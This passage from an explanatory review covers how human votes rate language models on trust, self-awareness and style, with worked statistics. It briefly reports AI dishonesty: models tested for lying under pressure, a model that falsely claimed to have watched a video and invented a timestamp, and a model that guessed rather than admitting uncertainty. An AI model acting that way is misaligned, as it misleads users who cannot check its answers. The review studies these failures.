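If two raters judge the same pairs, the simplest measure of agreement is the share of pairs on which they give the same verdict. Some of those matches would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

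κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each option. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kanaan and colleagues' raters agreed on 87% of pairs and had a kappa of 0.786, which implies a chance agreement of about 39%.

Kappa can be misleading when nearly every verdict is the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports a set of judgments with 97.6% raw agreement but a kappa (in a version for more than two raters) of only 0.324. Almost every label was "same", so the agreement expected by chance was about 96%. A rule that rejected data with a low kappa would have discarded these judgments, even though the raters almost always agreed.

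Ties can also make raters look more divided than they are. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Agreement among five raters was moderate, at 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance. But 63% of their disagreements were about whether a difference was big enough to count, with one rater calling a tie and the other picking a winner. When both raters picked a winner, they seldom chose opposite ones, and their average kappa was 0.68.

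The researchers excluded a sixth rater because that rater agreed less with the other five (0.49) than the five agreed with one another (0.56). Excluding such a person may remove careless work, but it may also remove a genuine minority preference and make the remaining raters look more unanimous. *DARC* instead treats disagreement as information about how people's preferences differ.

Sun and colleagues had only one rater per pair, so they could not measure agreement between raters. Their kappa of 0.92 measures agreement between people and the automatic scorer. High agreement between raters would not have shown that the raters were right, since a confident tone can mislead everyone in the same direction.

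### Single ratings, best–worst choices and A/B tests

Pairwise comparison, often called A/B testing, is not the only way to collect preferences. Popp and colleagues compared it with three other methods, using the same eight texts about why a company conducts listening tests. Some participants rated each text from 1 to 5. Others chose the best and worst of four texts at a time, or said whether a text met each criterion. The A/B group compared every possible pair, 28 in all. Five people used each method, and the researchers estimated how many would be needed to compare the four models reliably:

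| Method | Average time per person | People needed | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ratings, 1 to 5 | 26 minutes | 32 | €169 |
| Best–worst choices | 38 minutes | 285 | €2,179 |
| Yes/no agreement | 33 minutes | 382 | €2,492 |
| A/B tests | 61 minutes | 299 | €3,673 |

GPT-4 ranked first overall and Mistral last with every method, but the order of the two models between them varied. Luminous Base ranked above Llama 2 in the A/B tests and below it in the best–worst choices. Popp and colleagues found no correlation between the model rankings from these two methods. With only four models, though, reversing the order of one pair changes the rank correlation they used by about 0.33. The methods agreed better on the eight individual texts, except that best–worst choices differed from the other methods on comprehensibility.

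The cost estimates are also rough, since they extrapolate from five people per method. Popp and colleagues recommend single ratings as the cheapest option and consider all four methods valid, partly because the results correlated with each text's similarity to a reference answer. This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had used the same similarity measure to select the bad texts, so some of it was built in.

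People use rating scales differently. Comparisons avoid this problem because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree completely about which of two claims looks better. When Kanaan and colleagues' two raters scored 180 claims for trustworthiness from 1 to 5, one rater's scores averaged 3.53 and the other's 2.75. They gave the same score to only 46.1% of the claims, far below their 87% agreement on pairs. Part of that gap arises because a five-point scale offers more ways to disagree than a choice between two items and a tie.

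A/B tests also don't need to compare every pair. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* used six answers to each prompt, which makes 15 possible pairs. It arranged the answers in a circle and compared each one only with its two neighbours, which took six comparisons. A statistical model can then use the results to estimate how answers that weren't compared directly would compare.

### From votes to scores

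The Bradley–Terry model does this by giving each system a single score. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, the probability that A wins is:

*p*(A beats B) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning. If A's score is 0.6 higher, A wins about 65% of the time. A program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so HUMAINE sets the total of all scores to zero.

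The model can also predict results for pairs that nobody has compared. If A is 0.6 above B, and B is 0.6 above C, A should beat C about 77% of the time. This prediction assumes that one scale can describe everyone's preferences. If raters prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its tone and C to A for its brevity, no set of three scores can reproduce that cycle. The basic model also treats the scores as fixed, although raters' standards may change as they get used to better AI models.

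Researchers can add other terms. *DIAL* (2026) notes that the model can include the order of display, which in effect gives the first answer a small bonus or penalty and estimates its size from the votes. HUMAINE's version has a term for ties:

*p*(A) = e^η / *Z*

*p*(tie) = ν / *Z*

*p*(B) = e^−η / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of the three numerators, e^η + ν + e^(−η), so the probabilities add up to one. η (eta) is the advantage of A over B, and ν (nu) is how readily raters declare a tie on a given question. The odds of A winning rather than B are e^(2η), so an η of 0.3 corresponds to a gap of 0.6 in the basic model.

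With η at 0.3, e^η is 1.35 and e^−η is 0.74. Here are the results for two values of ν, chosen to give about the same tie rates as HUMAINE's question on trust, ethics and safety (65%) and its question on the overall winner (10%):

| | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 3.71 | 23% | 64% | 13% | 0.55 |
| ν = 0.22 | 58% | 10% | 32% | 0.63 |

If the researchers drop the ties, both rows become 65% for A and 35% for B. A reader who saw only "65% found A more trustworthy" would not know that most raters saw no difference. HUMAINE instead gives half a point for a tie, which produces the averages in the last column. A's lead then looks smaller on the question with more ties, even though A's advantage, η, is the same on both.

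### How many votes are enough

Even a perfectly designed comparison has sampling error, because another set of raters and prompts would give a somewhat different result. For a win share *p* based on *n* independent votes, an approximate 95% interval is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If a model wins 60 of 100 votes, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from roughly 50% to 70%, so the model may be well ahead or barely ahead. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many votes, so 240 wins in 400 would give about 55% to 65%.

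Ties reduce the number of votes that can separate the models. With ν at 3.71, 100 comparisons yield about 36 decisive votes. If one model wins 65% of those, the interval for its share is about 49% to 81%. With ν at 0.22, there are about 90 decisive votes, and the same share has an interval of 55% to 75%. A study large enough to find an overall winner may therefore be much too small to show which model people trust more.

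The formula also assumes that each vote provides new information. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, the 600 human verdicts came from five people judging the same 120 pairs, which came from 20 prompts. Suppose one model won 60% of the votes in another study with the same number of raters and pairs. Treating the 600 votes as independent would give a margin of about 4 percentage points. But if all five raters always agreed, there would be only 120 separate results, and the margin would be about 9 points. Adding raters to the same pairs would not reduce the margin, so the researchers would need more prompts.

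## Studies that ask raters about trust and self-awareness

In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues asked people about trust separately from their overall preference. The researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. The 23,404 participants compared 28 models, two at a time, and continued each conversation for at least three turns before voting. The median conversation had six turns, and the task took about 15 minutes.

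Participants then chose one of the models or a tie on each of five questions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model handled the conversation, "Trust, Ethics & Safety", and "Overall Winner". The trust question covered reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety, so it mixed performance trust with moral trust. A rater who found one model more reliable and the other more transparent could not record both judgments.

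Petrova and colleagues arrived at these questions through a pilot study, in which 514 people rated their experience with six models on 30 scales. Ratings of many qualities were so closely correlated that the researchers could not separate them. In one analysis, the estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was above 1, an impossible value that suggests people were rating the same thing twice. A halo effect would produce this pattern. Trust was somewhat more distinct, though it still correlated with general performance. Honesty shared a single scale with empathy and fairness in the pilot, under the heading of personality.

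### Why most trust votes were ties

Raters voted for a tie on trust in 65% of comparisons, but on the overall winner in only 10%. So in at least 55% of comparisons, they saw no difference in trust and still picked an overall winner, which means a perceived difference in trustworthiness can't have decided those votes.

Petrova and colleagues say the ties may have occurred because the models have become about equally safe, or because ordinary conversations do not give people enough to judge trust by. An earlier post about the project, Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025), suggests that the question may not have applied to many conversations. The form had no "not applicable" option, so raters with nothing to judge by would probably have chosen a tie.

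The topics make the second explanation plausible. GPT-4.1 later classified 71.5% of the transcripts as information seeking. It judged that users had achieved their purpose in 92.6% of conversations. Few of these users would have seen a model under any pressure to lie. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%. Trust matters a great deal in health conversations, but most users can't tell whether medical advice is right.

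HUMAINE paired models with an algorithm that favoured close matches, because those comparisons are the most informative, and this probably added some ties. However, raters answered all five questions about the same pairs, so the pairing can't explain why the trust question had so many more ties than the question about the overall winner.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides better evidence. It put 24 models through 904 scenarios designed to test honesty, safety and related behaviour. In one, a user with a flawed business plan mentions experience at a startup accelerator, and the model has to keep criticising the plan. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations, and the share handled well ranged from 42.8% to 90.0% across models. Models that seem alike in a chat about cooking can therefore behave very differently when they are under pressure to be dishonest.

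People could see these differences too. Petrova and Burden had five participants score each of 50 conversations, and agreement was fairly high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73), especially on the failures. These raters had a scoring guide and a list of good and bad behaviours, and 20 of the 50 conversations were clear passes or failures, so unaided users would probably agree less. The two studies also tested different sets of models. Still, the results favour the explanation that HUMAINE's conversations seldom tested trust over the one that the models were equally trustworthy.

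### Rankings by question and by age

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The other models' ranks depended more on what raters were asked. Grok 3 came second on task performance and reasoning but eighth on both communication style and the smoothness of the conversation. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came second on smoothness, seventh on task performance and twelfth on trust. People can evidently enjoy talking to a model without finding it especially trustworthy.

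The trust ranking is less precise than the others because only about a third of the trust votes were decisive. Even first place is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads on every question in the 2026 paper, but Prolific reported a small edge for Grok 3 on trust in its 2025 post and advised caution because the data were so noisy.

Model rankings varied more with raters' age than with their ethnicity or politics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Older people also declared more ties. On task performance, ties rose from 32% in the youngest group to 39% in the oldest.

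These shifts in rank reflect small differences in taste. Many models in the lower part of the table had almost the same score, so a small difference can move one of them several places. The shifts are therefore compatible with Prolific's later summary of more than 100,000 comparisons, which reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge.

### What the 69% trust score counts

Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In December, VentureBeat reported that Gemini 3 Pro's trust score in HUMAINE was 69%, up from 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By then the project had collected votes from nearly 27,000 people on 29 models, according to Prolific. The 69% and 16% are almost certainly not the shares of people who trusted each model, though many readers will have taken them that way.

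VentureBeat's article also describes Gemini 3 as ranking first on trust "69% of the time across demographic subgroups". This wording matches the P(Best) column on the HUMAINE leaderboard, which is separate from the column for average points. The leaderboard's statistical model generates many sets of scores compatible with the votes, and P(Best) is the share of those sets in which a given AI model comes first. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* names Gemini 3 Pro as the overall winner but gives no trust percentage, so linking the 69% to P(Best) is an inference, though the arithmetic strongly supports it.

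If 65% of the trust votes were still ties worth half a point each, a model would score 32.5% if it lost all the remaining votes and 67.5% if it won them all. Both 16% and 69% are outside that range. The figures also don't fit a count of HUMAINE's 22 demographic groups, because first place in 15 groups would be 68% and first place in 16 would be 73%.

VentureBeat also reported that DeepSeek V3 led on communication style with 43%. This could be the model's probability of being the best, which can easily be below 50% for the leader when several models are close. It can't be the model's average share of the available points, because the average model gets exactly half and the leader can't score below average.

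P(Best) measures how certain it is that a model ranks first, not how large its lead is. If only two models are in contention, a P(Best) of 69% corresponds to a lead of half a standard error, which is well within the range of chance. With four times as many votes and the same lead, P(Best) would rise to 84%, even though people trusted the model no more than before. Six equally trusted models would each have a P(Best) of about 17%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 16% isn't evidence that people distrusted it.

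The article states that users had become five times more likely to choose the model in blind comparisons, which can't be true of win rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the earlier overall ranking, so it must have averaged at least half the points. With 10% ties, it would have won at least 45% of its comparisons, and five times that is more than 100%. The claim may come from dividing 69 by 16, which gives 4.3.

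### The same model on direct tests

Gemini 3 Pro had mixed results on direct tests around that time, and it did badly at declining to answer. AA-Omniscience, a factual test run by Artificial Analysis, includes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. Around its launch, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, against 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. At a rate of 88%, a model that answered 50 out of 100 questions correctly would get 44 of the others wrong and decline six.

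On 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) published results from its own FACTS benchmarks, which test factual accuracy in several settings, including answering from memory and answering by searching. Gemini 3 Pro scored 68.8%, the highest of 15 models. That this score is close to the 69% for trust is a coincidence.

Gemini 3 Pro handled 70.9% of the scenarios that Petrova and Burden used well, ranking sixth of 24 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0%. The 8.5-point improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is much smaller than the change from 16% to 69%. These totals cover safety and several other categories as well as honesty, although models that did well in one category tended to do well in the rest.

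| Measure | What the percentage counts | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE trust question | Probability of having the highest score (probable meaning) | 69% |
| FACTS | Overall score for factual accuracy | 68.8% |
| Scenarios under pressure | Scenarios handled well | 70.9% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly | 88% |

A user could have good reason to trust Gemini 3 Pro, because it was more accurate than its rivals on FACTS. But it was also much more likely than Claude Sonnet 4.5 to guess when it didn't know, and a user who can't check its answers can't tell when it is guessing. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the model won because of its breadth of knowledge, its consistency and "a personality and a style" with wide appeal. Only breadth of knowledge has much to do with accuracy, and none of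 the three is the same as honesty.

Gemini 2.5 Pro shows a similar gap between votes and tests. Petrova and colleagues note that it ranked first on HUMAINE but 13th on HELM, a collection of technical benchmarks.

Raters with more expertise would help with accuracy, but their votes can also depart from their own judgments of safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares clinicians' choices between two answers with the safety scores the same clinicians gave them. In 19.8% of the votes, the chosen answer had no safety advantage on any criterion. Some of those pairs may have been equally safe, so the clinicians would reasonably have chosen on other grounds. Even so, nobody could recover the safety scores from the votes alone.

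### Asking raters about self-awareness

*Think²* (Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma, 2026) tested whether a particular prompt makes a model's reasoning look more trustworthy and self-aware. Unlike HUMAINE, it asked directly about self-awareness. The prompt is based on the psychologist Ann Brown's description of how people regulate their own thinking by planning, monitoring and evaluating. For a school mathematics problem, the prompt tells the model to classify the problem, outline the steps and predict what kind of number the answer should be. The model then works through the plan, checks any step that seems complex, states any change of plan and compares the result with its prediction.

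The raters were volunteers at the researchers' institute who had a degree or were studying for one. Each judged ten of the 580 pairs of answers. All the answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that reasons before it replies. Some questions were school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The others came from CorrectBench, in which the model reviews a previous answer to a common-sense question. In each pair, the model wrote one answer with the Ann Brown prompt and the other with a simpler prompt. The volunteers did not know which was which, and the interface randomised the order.

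The volunteers first examined each answer separately, recording whether it acknowledged uncertainty, identified a specific error and tried to fix it. They then compared the two answers on three questions. "Trustworthiness" meant avoiding confident hallucinations and matching certainty to correctness. "Self-awareness" meant "explicit self-monitoring and recognition of limitations". "Real-world preference" meant overall suitability for practical use. The Ann Brown prompt won by a wide margin on all three:

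| Ann Brown prompt against | Trustworthiness | Self-awareness | Real-world preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 86.0% | 89.4% | 78.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 82.0% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| "Zero-shot" prompt | 83.8% | 79.2% | 82.9% |
| All three | 84.1% | 84.2% | 80.0% |

These win rates exclude ties, and Elenjical and colleagues don't report how many there were. If 10% of the trustworthiness votes were ties, the Ann Brown prompt won about 76% of all comparisons. If 65% were ties, as in HUMAINE, it won 29% and lost 6%.

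The choice of comparison prompts also matters. The paper describes its standard prompt as zero-shot, meaning that it contains no worked examples, but does not explain how the separate "zero-shot" condition differed. It also tests an existing "metacognitive" prompt, which tells the model to reassess its work and state its confidence. That prompt appears in the accuracy results but not, at least under its own name, in the human comparison. It would have been the most informative comparison because its answers should also contain visible self-checking.

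### Does visible self-checking track errors?

Psychologists usually divide metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, into assessing oneself and using that assessment to decide what to do next. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that many methods for language models apply the idea only loosely. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) separates research on whether models have such abilities from research that uses techniques borrowed from metacognition, such as self-reflection, to get better results. The Ann Brown prompt belongs to the second kind, so its success with raters doesn't show that the model can assess its own limits.

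The wording of the question makes the inference especially weak. The model was prompted to write out its monitoring, and the volunteers then chose the answer with more explicit monitoring, so a model could win the comparison simply by following its instructions. Just before the comparison, the volunteers had also answered several questions about acknowledged uncertainty and attempted corrections, which may have made them value those features more. Although the interface hid the prompts, the volunteers could probably recognise an answer laid out in planning, monitoring and evaluation phases.

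The Ann Brown prompt hardly changed accuracy. Qwen3-8B got 91.65% of the GSM8K problems right with it, against 90.89% with step-by-step reasoning and 91.72% with the standard prompt. On CorrectBench it scored 82.56%, against 82.15% with step-by-step reasoning and 79.03% with the standard prompt. Greater accuracy therefore explains very little of the Ann Brown prompt's 82% win rate over step-by-step reasoning, though volunteers could reasonably have preferred its answers for being easier to follow.

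Elenjical and colleagues did not measure calibration. They did measure self-correction, by following up the cases in which the model had made an error:

| | Errors recorded | Explicitly aware of an error | Diagnosed it correctly | Improved the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann Brown prompt | 24 | 15 (62.5%) | 14 (58.3%) | 12 (50.0%) |
| Standard prompt | 20 | 8 (40.0%) | 5 (25.0%) | 1 (5.0%) |
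| Step-by-step reasoning | 12 | 7 (58.3%) | 4 (33.3%) | 3 (25.0%) |
| "Zero-shot" prompt | 11 | 7 (63.6%) | 3 (27.3%) | 3 (27.3%) |

This is the study's best evidence that the prompt changes more than the style of the answers. With it, the model found and fixed its errors more often. Elenjical and colleagues call this a threefold improvement in self-correction, because the model improved 50% of answers with this prompt and only 16.3% with the other three combined. But much of that gap comes from the standard prompt, with which the model improved only one of 20 answers. With the other two prompts, it improved six of 23, or 26%, and with so few errors the difference between 26% and 50% could be chance.

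The awareness column is the most relevant to the votes. When the model was wrong, it was no more likely to be explicitly aware of an error with the Ann Brown prompt than with the "zero-shot" prompt. Yet the volunteers judged the Ann Brown answers more self-aware in 79.2% of their decisive votes on that comparison. Most of those votes can't have been responses to a model catching its own mistakes, because the study recorded only 67 errors across all 580 pairs. In at least 513 pairs (88%), neither answer contained a recorded error.

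The human study recorded fewer errors than expected. Qwen3-8B's scores with the Ann Brown prompt imply that about 8% of its GSM8K answers and 17% of its CorrectBench answers were wrong. A random sample of 580 should therefore contain at least 48 wrong answers, whatever the mix of questions, but the study recorded 24. The same calculation also gives at least 48 for the rival prompts, and the study recorded 43. The sample may have been easier than the full benchmarks, or the researchers may have defined errors more narrowly. More worryingly, the volunteers may have overlooked mistakes, especially in answers that ended with a reassuring check. If so, the Ann Brown prompt's lower error rate (4.1% against 7.4%) would be partly due to its persuasiveness.

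### Measurements that would settle it

The table covers only errors, so it can't show whether a model's expressed doubt is informative. That also requires counting how often the model expresses doubt about correct answers.

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions, and both get the same 80 right. The cautious-sounding model adds a warning of a possible mistake to every answer. The selective model adds one to 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 8 of its 80 right ones. If raters consider an answer with a warning more self-aware and call a tie when both answers have one, the cautious-sounding model wins 80 comparisons and ties 20, a win rate of 100% with ties excluded.

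The cautious-sounding model's warnings are useless, however, because an answer with a warning is no more likely to be wrong than any other. The selective model's answers are wrong 60% of the time when it gives a warning and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Its AUROC is 0.75, while the cautious-sounding model's is 0.5, the same as guessing. The cautious-sounding model would still look better in a table of errors alone, because it flags all 20 of its mistakes while the selective model flags 12.

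The smallest useful addition to a study like *Think²* would be to record the model's doubts about both right and wrong answers, judging correctness by an answer key instead of the volunteers' impressions. Asking the model for a confidence figure with every prompt would also let researchers calculate a Brier score. Any such score should separate self-knowledge from ability. *AI Awareness* (2025) describes a "decoupled metacognition score" that does this by measuring how well a model predicts its failures separately from how often it fails.

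Researchers could also test the votes by adding a generic paragraph to finished answers, in which the model appears to check its work, and leaving the reasoning and final answer unchanged. If raters found these answers more self-aware than the originals, the added paragraph alone would explain the difference.

Elenjical and colleagues also ran the prompts on Llama-3-8B, an older model without special training in reasoning, and the Ann Brown prompt reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 80.71% to 69.55%. The volunteers saw only Qwen's answers. If they had compared Llama's answers and still preferred the Ann Brown version more than 80% of the time, they would have been choosing the less accurate system for its visible care. If their preference had reversed, the votes would be much stronger evidence of reliability.

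A model's doubts may track its errors even if it has no special information about itself, since some questions are obviously hard and anyone could guess that the answer might be wrong. *Beyond Confidence* describes a stricter definition of metacognition, which requires a model to have information about itself that other models don't have. To apply it, researchers could show a second model the same questions and answers and ask it to predict the errors. The first model would meet the definition only if it predicted its own errors better than the second model did.

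## What votes on public comparison sites reveal

Public comparison sites collect far more votes than most controlled studies, and the voters ask their own questions. On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Unlike HUMAINE, Arena has no separate question about trust, so a single vote reflects whatever the visitor cared about.

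The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, which opened to the public in October 2024. In most votes, visitors compare two randomly chosen models, but they can also select the pair themselves. Compar:IA offers its data to companies and researchers for training new models, so the votes can influence later models as well as rank existing ones.

Voters on both sites choose to visit and to vote, so they may not be typical users. They also know what they wanted from the prompt, which a hired rater can only guess.

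### Adjusting scores for style

Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. One reason it gives in Arena's *FAQ* is that the model can easily take extra features into account, and Arena uses this to adjust for style. In the basic model, the log-odds that A beats B are the difference between their scores, *a* − *b*. Style adjustment adds a term for each measured difference between the two answers:

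log-odds(A beats B) = (*a* − *b*) + Σ γ*f* Δ*f*

Here Δ*f* is the amount of feature *f* in A's answer minus the amount in B's, in standard deviations. The features include length and formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. γ*f* (gamma) is the weight given to that feature. A program estimates the weights and the scores together from the votes.

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, a log-odds of 0.41, and A's answers are usually one standard deviation longer. If that much extra length adds 0.30 to the log-odds of winning across the site, adjusting for length reduces A's lead to 0.11. A's predicted win rate against B is then 53% for answers of equal length.

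The program can separate voters' preference for long answers from their preference for model A because A's answers vary in length. If A wins more often with its longer answers than with its shorter ones, the program attributes that difference to length.

Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that uses the same method on its own votes. The adjustment doesn't measure whether an answer is true or remove any advantage a model gains from a confident tone.

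### How much accuracy is worth

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated how much Arena's users care about accuracy compared with style. The study used 115,396 votes on English-language prompts from mid-2024 and mid-2025, covering 105 models. An AI judge, GLM 5.2, scored the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. Another language model classified tone and hedging, and a program measured length, formatting and readability.

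The researchers then fitted a statistical model of users' choices, in which each answer has a value that depends on its accuracy, its style and the AI model that wrote it. Values are in log-odds, so if one answer's value is 0.4 higher than the other's, users choose it about 60% of the time when they don't reject both. The researchers used the votes to estimate how much each step down from 10 on the accuracy scale lowers an answer's value, rather than assuming that every step matters equally.

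Accuracy had the largest effect of anything they measured, but most of that effect was at the bottom of the scale. These are the results for an average user and an average prompt, with style and model held equal:

| Accuracy score of the rival answer | Cost compared with a score of 10 (log-odds) | How often the perfect answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
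| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |

An answer scored 7 for accuracy beats one scored 3 in 73% of cases, although the gap between those scores is only slightly larger than the gap between 10 and 7. The judge's scoring guide allows a minor error or an unsupported claim at 6 or 7. An answer scored 0 or 1 is fundamentally wrong, invented or off the point. In one example that scored 0, a user asked when a player came up to bat in a YouTube video. The model claimed to have watched the video, which it could not do, and made up a time. The user could have discovered this by opening the video.

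Users may not notice minor errors, or they may notice them and not mind. Either would produce the same 57%, so we can't tell from the votes which is happening. The distinction matters because 69% of the answers scored 7 or higher. In most comparisons between good models, then, the remaining differences in accuracy change few votes.

Length can outweigh such differences. An answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one wins 60% of the time. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, one standard deviation longer means roughly three times as long. On these estimates, an answer with a perfect score would lose slightly more often than it won against an answer that scored 7 and was three times as long.

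Accuracy also matters less on prompts that tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, where a perfect answer's win rate against one scored 7 falls from 57% to 54%.

### Who ignores accuracy

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give judged accuracy no weight, while a user at the 75th percentile gives it 1.6 times the average weight. They treated every vote as independent, without tracking individual voters, and inferred how much users differ from the pattern of choices. Someone who cares about accuracy when asking about medicine but not when asking for a joke would add to the estimated differences, so the 16% may partly reflect people who ignore accuracy only for some requests.

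The figure also depends on the main version of the choice model, which assumes that nobody prefers inaccurate answers, so the lowest possible weight is zero. When the researchers removed this restriction, the model fitted the data about equally well and estimated that 10% of users mildly preferred less accurate answers. A third version, which sorted users into three groups, fitted better than either. It gave 35% of users a weight near zero, 48% about a fifth of the average weight and 17% more than five times the average. In all three versions, users differ greatly in how much accuracy affects their votes, but the share who ignore it is very uncertain.

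The slight preference for inaccurate answers may have explanations other than a wish to be misled. A voter who holds a false belief may prefer the answer that repeats it, and one who asked for a wild story may be annoyed by corrections. The AI judge may also have marked some good answers as bad.

To check the judge, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 score a sample of the same answers. With scores grouped as low, middle or high, the two judges agreed on 81% of answers, with a kappa of 0.60. They agreed much less about the middle group: the second judge also rated only 46% of the first judge's middle answers as middle. If the first judge's mistakes were random, they would make accuracy seem less important to voters than it is. But if the judge and the voter both believed a fluent falsehood, the vote would be wrongly counted as support for an accurate answer. Agreement between two AI judges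 can't rule that out, because both might believe the same falsehood.

Matching answers more closely to each user's tastes can mean choosing models that score lower on benchmarks. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a system that collected answers from ten models and picked the one each user would like most. They predicted that users would prefer its pick to the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user, 65% of the time. But the models it picked averaged 63 on an index of benchmark scores, compared with 70 for Gemini.

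### A small average penalty for hedging

Tentative hedging lowered an answer's value by 0.10, so a hedged answer won about 47.5% of the time against an equally accurate one without the hedge. A drop in accuracy from 10 to 9 lowered the value more. The researchers counted "assertive hedging" separately and found that it lowered the value by 0.05, for a win rate of just under 49%.

These penalties are much smaller than the one in the earlier television example, in which raters who couldn't check the facts chose the unhedged answer 70% of the time. If they chose it only 52.5% of the time, the hedged right answer would win if more than about 5% of raters could check, rather than 29%. However, the Arena estimate averages over many kinds of hedge. An answer may lose many votes for saying "I am not sure" beside the one fact the user wanted, but very few for saying "This usually takes a week."

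Users also varied in their taste for tentative hedging, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.30, three times the size of the average penalty. If that estimate is right, about 37% of users prefer the answer with the hedge. That share is imprecise because the standard deviation has a standard error of 0.14.

Voters reward calibration if they like hedges on answers that are likely to be wrong and dislike them on answers that are likely to be right. The choice model cannot show whether they do, because it gives hedging the same value whatever the answer's accuracy. If well-informed voters strongly favoured hedges on wrong answers and strongly opposed them on right ones, the two preferences would largely cancel out in the average, and the result would be similar to that from voters who ignored hedges. Researchers could test for this pattern in the same votes by letting the value of a hedge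 change with the accuracy score.

### How presentation changes the ranking on Compar:IA

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied style on Compar:IA, where Zilinskas works. They started with 137,293 French-language votes that had a clear winner. For each vote, they reconstructed only the text the voter could see when voting.

When they considered formatting alone, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning. Much of this advantage overlapped with other features, because long answers tend to have more bold text, more headings and more lists. With length and language in the same model, these were the main results:

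| One standard deviation more of | Change in the odds of winning | Win rate from an even start |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch, averaged over the answer. It is almost unrelated to total length, but it may partly reflect specific names and technical terms. Leaving out capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names, lowered the figure only to 13.3%.

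The two figures for length aren't comparable, although length looks less important here than on Arena. Zilinskas and colleagues used the difference in token count, while Fradkin and colleagues used the logarithm of length, which treats every doubling alike. The studies also adjusted for different features.

Small advantages on each vote can still change a ranking considerably when many models have similar scores. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On the live site in July 2026, adjusting only for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

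Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with seven benchmarks that do not use votes. Adjusting for formatting lowered the rank correlation (1 would mean an identical order) on all seven, but never by enough to rule out chance. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Many readers would nonetheless find the adjusted order more believable, since they expect GPT-5.3 to be near the top.

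There is no evidence that adjustment makes the ranking a better guide to capability, and the differences are too uncertain to show that it makes it a worse one. The comparison covered at most 38 models and did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, the two most striking cases. The benchmarks measure capability, so even a ranking that matched them perfectly could favour models that lie under pressure.

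The votes cannot show whether bold text causes an answer to win. A model that understands a question well may organise its answer better and bold the key points, so voters may be choosing the answer for its quality. Voters may also like bold text whatever it emphasises. To find out, researchers would have to show different voters the same words with and without the formatting.

Such an experiment might find that formatting matters most when voters have little else to judge by. In conversations with a single question, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8%, compared with 3.1% in longer conversations. The figure for vocabulary variety hardly changed. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as having harder tasks or more patience.

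### Is length a bias or a sign of completeness?

An experiment that varies an answer's length must also change its words, unlike one that varies only the formatting. Style adjustment corrects for length in the same way whether the extra words repeat earlier points or add a warning, an example or a second option that the user needed.

Some evidence suggests that voters favour completeness. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) had users compare two full analyses of their own data and optionally give reasons for their votes. The most common reason was "more complete", although "more accurate" was also on the list. A user may honestly give that reason and still be mistaken, since a longer report can look more complete than it is.

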